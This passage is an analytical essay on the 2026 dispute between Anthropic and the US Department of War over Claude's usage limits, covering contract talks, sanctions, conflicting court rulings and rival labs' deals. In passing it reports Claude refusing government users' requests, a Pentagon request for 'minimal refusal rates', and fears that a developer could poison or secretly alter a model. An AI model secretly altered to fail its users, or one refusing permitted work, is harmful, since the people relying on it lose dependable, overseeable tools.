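That same day, The Information published a memo Amodei had written to employees on February 27. In it, he attacked OpenAI's deal with the department and accused the administration of disfavoring Anthropic for not supporting Trump. Semafor reported that officials were furious. Afterwards, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei still described productive talks about serving the department subject to "two narrow exceptions", but Michael announced that no negotiation was under way.

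The March 4 email makes it hard to believe that the two positions were irreconcilable. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic publicly. Since Amodei was still insisting on two exceptions a day or so later, any such deal would probably have had to include some form of them.

### Anthropic's case for the limits

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable to control them. A language model can invent facts or misjudge a situation, and its mistakes are more dangerous when it acts without supervision. In war, an error could kill American troops or civilians. In the part of his statement that PC Gamer quotes, Amodei accepts partly autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine and allows that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense. Because the objection is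 about reliability, this limit could end once models improve.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, doubts how firm the companies' limits are. The July 2025 contracts with all four labs included plans to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Anthropic could answer that "autonomous systems" covers much besides weapons that kill without human control. But the company had agreed to help the military with autonomy in general, so it was objecting to one use of it.

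Anthropic's argument about surveillance, by contrast, grows stronger as models improve, because a more capable model makes surveillance easier and more dangerous. Amodei's statement gave the example of records the government can buy without a warrant, which show where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with. Each record reveals little, but an AI system can combine millions of them into a profile of almost anyone. "All lawful uses" would permit this, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before such analysis was practical. Amodei also worried about reliability here, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

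The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the legal argument in a joint brief. They argued that existing law does not protect people in the United States from AI surveillance, which can invade privacy, discourage free speech and lead to discriminatory profiling (ACLU, 2026).

Anthropic declined to supply a tool, as any seller may, and was not trying to stop the government from doing anything lawful with other tools. This is a response to the objection that Congress should close gaps in the law and that a company should not close them by contract. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, but the offer was less helpful than it sounded because the department depended on Claude at the time and replacing it would take months.

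### The department's objection to a veto

Michael gave his fullest account in an August 2026 interview with the Ruthless podcast. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael said that when he took over the department's AI work, he found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's contract, including bans on using Claude to manage a battle or defend against a missile attack. He told the company that Boeing does not decide where the military flies the planes it buys.

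Michael described putting two cases to Anthropic. In the first, a swarm of drones approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI must separate the decoys from the real threats and aim a laser. He said Anthropic thought it could work something out. In the second, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond. He said the company's answer was "call me", and that 20 people in the room heard it.

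CDR Salamander's argument does not depend on whether that remark was made. He argues that commanders need to know before a battle what their tools will be allowed to do, and that a contract requiring them to interpret a supplier's policy or ask for an exception makes planning harder. He compares the limits to the conditions that some governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan, where planners could have 2,500 soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 into combat. In his view, if every AI supplier set its own limits, the military would have to plan around all of them.

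Michael also worried about the department's dependence on one vendor, saying it was "single-threaded" and needed time to bring in others. On another podcast, quoted by Semafor, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had its maker's "policy bias", though he did not mind Boeing using Claude for commercial jets. Fortune (2026) reported that he feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military.

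The strongest part of this case concerns democratic authority, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the managers who write Anthropic's policies. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Amodei replied, in a note quoted by Futurism, that the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

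The record supports Amodei on several points. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Amodei had told Hegseth he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation, and Anthropic's spokesman said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense. Most of the 25 pages that Michael described were presumably gone by the time the talks broke down. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking with another military contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael was not neutral either, since financial disclosures show he had held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

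The Boeing comparison is a fair challenge to only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on surveillance. Aircraft makers tell customers how fast or how high a plane can safely fly, and a warning that Claude cannot be trusted to control weapons resembles that. But aircraft makers don't forbid the air force to fly legally over certain cities. To defend the surveillance limit, Anthropic had to claim a right to refuse on moral grounds, and the department could respond by buying from someone else.

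### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

xAI accepted first. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), it had agreed by mid-February to the department's terms at every level of classification. A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, though people close to the talks were less sure.

OpenAI signed an amendment for classified work dated February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. It asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

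The contract language is weaker than those limits suggest. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it could presumably loosen that limit. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the rules as they stand today. In the clauses OpenAI published, only the directive on testing autonomous weapons has a date that might fix which version applies.

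On March 2 OpenAI added wording against "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had identified. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card", since an agency could say it had gathered Americans' data by accident. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, did not believe the contract contained that restriction.

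| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI after March 2 | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law | No separate limit made public |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or policy requires human control | No separate limit made public |
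| Supplier's control after delivery | None | Runs its own filters and has staff working with the military | Not public |

OpenAI relied more on technology. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and places cleared engineers with the military. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which its contract does not provide. The lack of an onboard model is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but a connected drone could in principle take orders from a model in a data center.

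Amodei was angry and criticizing a competitor when he called the arrangement "safety theater" in his memo, which went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder. On paper, OpenAI had more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic, which could neither see nor block anything. Yet the department accepted OpenAI's filters while accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto. It probably objected less to a supplier's technical power than to a contract in which the supplier's rules, rather than the law, set the outer limit.

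The department may have wanted weaker filters from OpenAI as well. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract documents with a request for "minimal refusal rates". The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, so outsiders cannot check how much control OpenAI kept.

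By May, the department had agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Google and Microsoft. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use".

### Did the promise decide it?

Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This is weak evidence of why Anthropic refused in February, because it comes from a declaration written for the lawsuit, when a principled motive helped the company's case. In the private emails that Lin quotes, Amodei based his argument on the models' failures and gaps in the law.

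The founding purpose is also too general to settle the question. Someone who believed in developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit could think a well-armed democracy served that purpose. The company had already dropped most of its restrictions on the military without concluding that it had betrayed its purpose. On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, it published the new safety policy that removed its promise to pause. The reasoning behind that change would also have justified accepting the department's terms, since rivals were ready to take the work.

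The two limits are a better candidate for a commitment that constrained Anthropic's decision. They had been in the military's terms from the start and applied to exactly what the department asked for. Anthropic kept them through months of private talks in which it conceded almost everything else, and it was willing to be replaced rather than give them up.

Concern about Claude's reliability explains part of the refusal. Amodei said openly that his position on weapons was a judgment about current models, and he left room to change it. But a company worried only about reliability could have warned the department in writing that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons, accepted "all lawful uses", and left the risk with the customer. Doing so would not have reduced the company's oversight, because it had none. Reliability also explains very little of the surveillance limit.

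Michael wrote in his risk memo that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations. The company gained admirers, and Amodei boasted in a memo to staff of having held the red lines "with integrity", so he evidently expected employees to care. But the limits were in military contracts well before most of the public had heard of them. By late February, Amodei had defended them so publicly that giving way would have embarrassed him, because it would have meant breaking a promise.

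The contract alone was a small sacrifice, worth at most $100 million a year. Half a year of it would have equaled about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Hegseth's threats put far more than that at risk, and Anthropic refused two days after hearing them. It may have expected to lose less than he threatened, because it thought he was bluffing or that a court would stop him, as Lin eventually did.

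A starting probability of 25% that Anthropic's written limits changed its decision seems fair. The company had turned away paying customers before, but it had also accepted Gulf money and was rewriting its safety policy that same week. The written limits, the private emails, the refusal after two threats and xAI's acceptance of the same terms are together perhaps six times as likely if the limits changed the decision as if they did not, which raises the probability to about 67%. The ratio is not higher because OpenAI professed the same limits and still found wording it could sign.

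Amodei's own convictions account for most of the remaining third. He had written about the danger of AI surveillance for years and might have refused this work even without limits in the contract. But the written limits made his position much easier to defend. Because they were already in place, the department had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic only had to refuse. If Anthropic had sold Claude to the military in 2024 without them, it would have had to demand new restrictions from a customer already using the model in war.

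## What the refusal cost Anthropic

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms on February 26, 2026, it risked losing a contract worth at most $200 million over two years. Over the next eight days the government also barred the company from every federal agency, told defense contractors to stop dealing with it, and formally labeled it a risk to national security. Anthropic forecast that these measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It has so far lost much less, partly because a court in California blocked most of them within a month.

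### Eight days of sanctions

On February 27, President Trump wrote on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and that the government "will not do business with them again". He gave agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help them do so.

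A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In her March ruling, reposted online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin wrote that the two posts would have, for example, barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website and barred a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude from being a defense contractor.

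Agencies acted at once, according to the August judgment of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration suspended all of Anthropic's models that day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders, and the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off access in the following week.

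Neither post cited a law. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal supply chain risk designations under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. Lin dates that order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

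| Measure | What it barred | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Claude by any federal agency | Blocked March 26, ruled unlawful August 27 |
| Hegseth's order, February 27 | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work for the military | Blocked March 26, ruled unlawful August 27 |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Blocked March 26, ruled unlawful August 27 |
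| Designation under a 2018 law | Anthropic's products in the department's supply chain | Upheld September 25, rehearing request pending |

### One dispute under two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute went to Lin in California. The two courts reached opposite results, in part because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

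Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared global supply chains left military computers open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In 2012 the department described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that Anthropic, an American company arguing over contract terms, did not fit the definition.

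The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic is obviously a person in the legal sense, so the judges in Washington had to decide only whether it might manipulate Claude. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Katsas gave three reasons:

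- Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks that the company wants to prevent.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".
- A recent argument over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that it would perform as needed.

Lin gave two of those points much less weight. The refusals that the government cited in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

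The department had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In Lin's court, it stopped defending that claim because evidence showed that Anthropic could not access the military's version after delivering it. The department argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the department had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its loss of trust in the company as a justification.

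The judges in Washington were more persuaded by the argument that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying at the May hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a sound reason to worry about AI in combat, but it applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models, which the department was buying.

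The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about switching Claude off. The 2018 law lets an agency give notice afterwards if it faces an urgent national security need. Katsas found that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough.

### Punishment for refusing or for speaking

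A buyer can drop a supplier that won't accept its terms, but the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticizing it. Lin therefore had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and whether the government would have taken the same steps if the company had refused without speaking publicly.

Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the sanctions. The department had worked with the two limits for two years without questioning whether it could trust Anthropic. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk only after newspapers had reported the dispute. The sanctions came one day after Amodei's public statement, in posts that attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his risk memo, Michael held the company's public "spat" against it. The government also told Lin it feared that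 Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract's terms. She took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have spared the company.

Katsas and Rao attributed the exclusion solely to Anthropic's refusal to accept a term the department "deemed essential", not to the company's support for AI regulation. In April the same court had called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces.

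The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts ruled on different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from military purchasing, which resembles an ordinary choice of supplier. Lin also reviewed a ban covering agencies with no military role and a boycott covering companies' private business. Dislike of Anthropic's contract terms doesn't explain why the Securities and Exchange Commission had to stop using Claude. But both courts considered Michael's memo, and they disagree about the motive for the formal designation.

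Lin's case on that narrower question is good but not overwhelming. Michael's summary of how the risk grew lists Anthropic's terms first, then its supposed demand for a role in approving operations, and only then its dealings with the press. Hegseth made his threats two days before Amodei's statement and tied them only to the terms. A private refusal would almost certainly still have ended the contract, and perhaps had an even chance of leading to a formal designation. The government-wide ban and the boycott seem much less likely without a public quarrel, perhaps one chance in four, because Michael was still trying to close a deal and a quiet refusal would have given Hegseth nobody to make an example of.

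The public quarrel also made it harder for Hegseth to accept the limits, because he would have appeared to lose to a company.

### Defenders of the designation

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts Lin's point that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but it does not justify keeping Claude out of the Treasury.

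In April, the D.C. Circuit had signaled sympathy for the government's position by refusing to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

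Not all conservatives agreed with him. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying" and pointed out that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude while it appealed Lin's order. Officials who really feared sabotage would have had good reason to restrict Claude in every way the courts still allowed.

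### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's view, so the summary most likely left out the word "not".

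On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

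Two legal commentators on Lawfare offer Anthropic some encouragement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements show that it had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and as of November 20 the court had not decided whether to take the case. The government's appeal against Lin's March order has been on hold since the spring, because both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

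### Forecasts and results

Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and some investors had raised similar concerns.

| What Anthropic feared | What happened |
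|---|---|
| Losing its Pentagon contract | The department canceled its contracts |
| Losing half or more of its defense-related revenue | Unclear: contractors began looking for alternatives in March, and the 2018-law designation still stands |
| Losing billions of dollars in total 2026 revenue | No visible sign, but the court blocked the broadest measures after 27 days |
| Customers leaving | One partner, with a contract worth millions a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration |
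| Investors losing confidence | They valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May |

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.7 billion (17.0 / 1.45), based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and Mowshowitz's estimate that revenue grew 45% between the two quarters. That leaves about $4.6 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion for the first quarter. Revenue in the quarter after the sanctions was therefore about two and a half times that of the quarter before.

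These figures don't show that the forecast was dishonest. Anthropic was predicting what would happen if the bans stayed in force, but they didn't. When the government cited Anthropic's growth as proof that the label had done no harm, Lin replied that results from after her March order were weak evidence of what the bans would have done. The forecast was also more alarming at the time, since a loss of $3 billion would have been about a sixth of a year's revenue at the first-quarter rate, but only about 4% at the third-quarter rate.

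The actual loss is probably a few hundred million dollars in 2026. This is a guess that assumes up to $100 million from the canceled contract and a similar or larger amount from lost sales through contractors. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will take in about $50 billion this year, and $300 million would be 0.6% of that.

Anthropic risked much more in February. If its managers saw a one-in-three chance that the bans would last all year and cost $3 billion, the expected loss was $1 billion, about ten times the contract's yearly value. They could not count on help from the courts, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that such caution would have been justified.

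The dispute may also have brought in customers and recruits, but the revenue figures don't show whether customers came because of it or because they wanted a better model. Support from outside the company is easier to see. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and investors such as the Omidyar Network. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities. Labs compete hard for researchers, so the respect of rivals' staff has some commercial value.

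The government remained interested in Anthropic's products. On April 17, ten days after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Claude only weeks before, and the National Security Agency is part of the department that had labeled Anthropic a risk.

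Lin saw this as further evidence that nobody seriously feared sabotage. Officials could reply that they needed the best tool for finding software flaws even if they distrusted its supplier, but the government gave her no evidence for that explanation. Anthropic could still attract agencies that had just banned it, which also shows why its refusal hurt it less than it would have hurt a weaker lab. The White House came back within two months, which a company whose model had close substitutes could not have expected.

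### The effect on other suppliers

Other companies suffered too. Four technology trade associations, listed in the D.C. Circuit's records as Industry Trade Associations (2026), filed briefs in both courts. In the brief Lin quotes, they described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships, and members that had to rebuild products containing Anthropic's work without clear guidance on what the rules required. They feared the government could do the same to any of them without findings or a hearing.

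The September ruling made those worries more serious. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court has widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors unsure where they stand. Anthropic similarly warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

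Both have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but the majority's reasoning does reach far beyond Anthropic. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs its own filters on the models it supplies to the military. The heads of other agencies can also use the 2018 law. OpenAI and Google are safe for now because the department is satisfied with their contracts. If the ruling stands, a lab that wants to keep a use limit against the military's wishes will have to plan for exclusion from the department's whole supply chain as well as the loss of its own contract.
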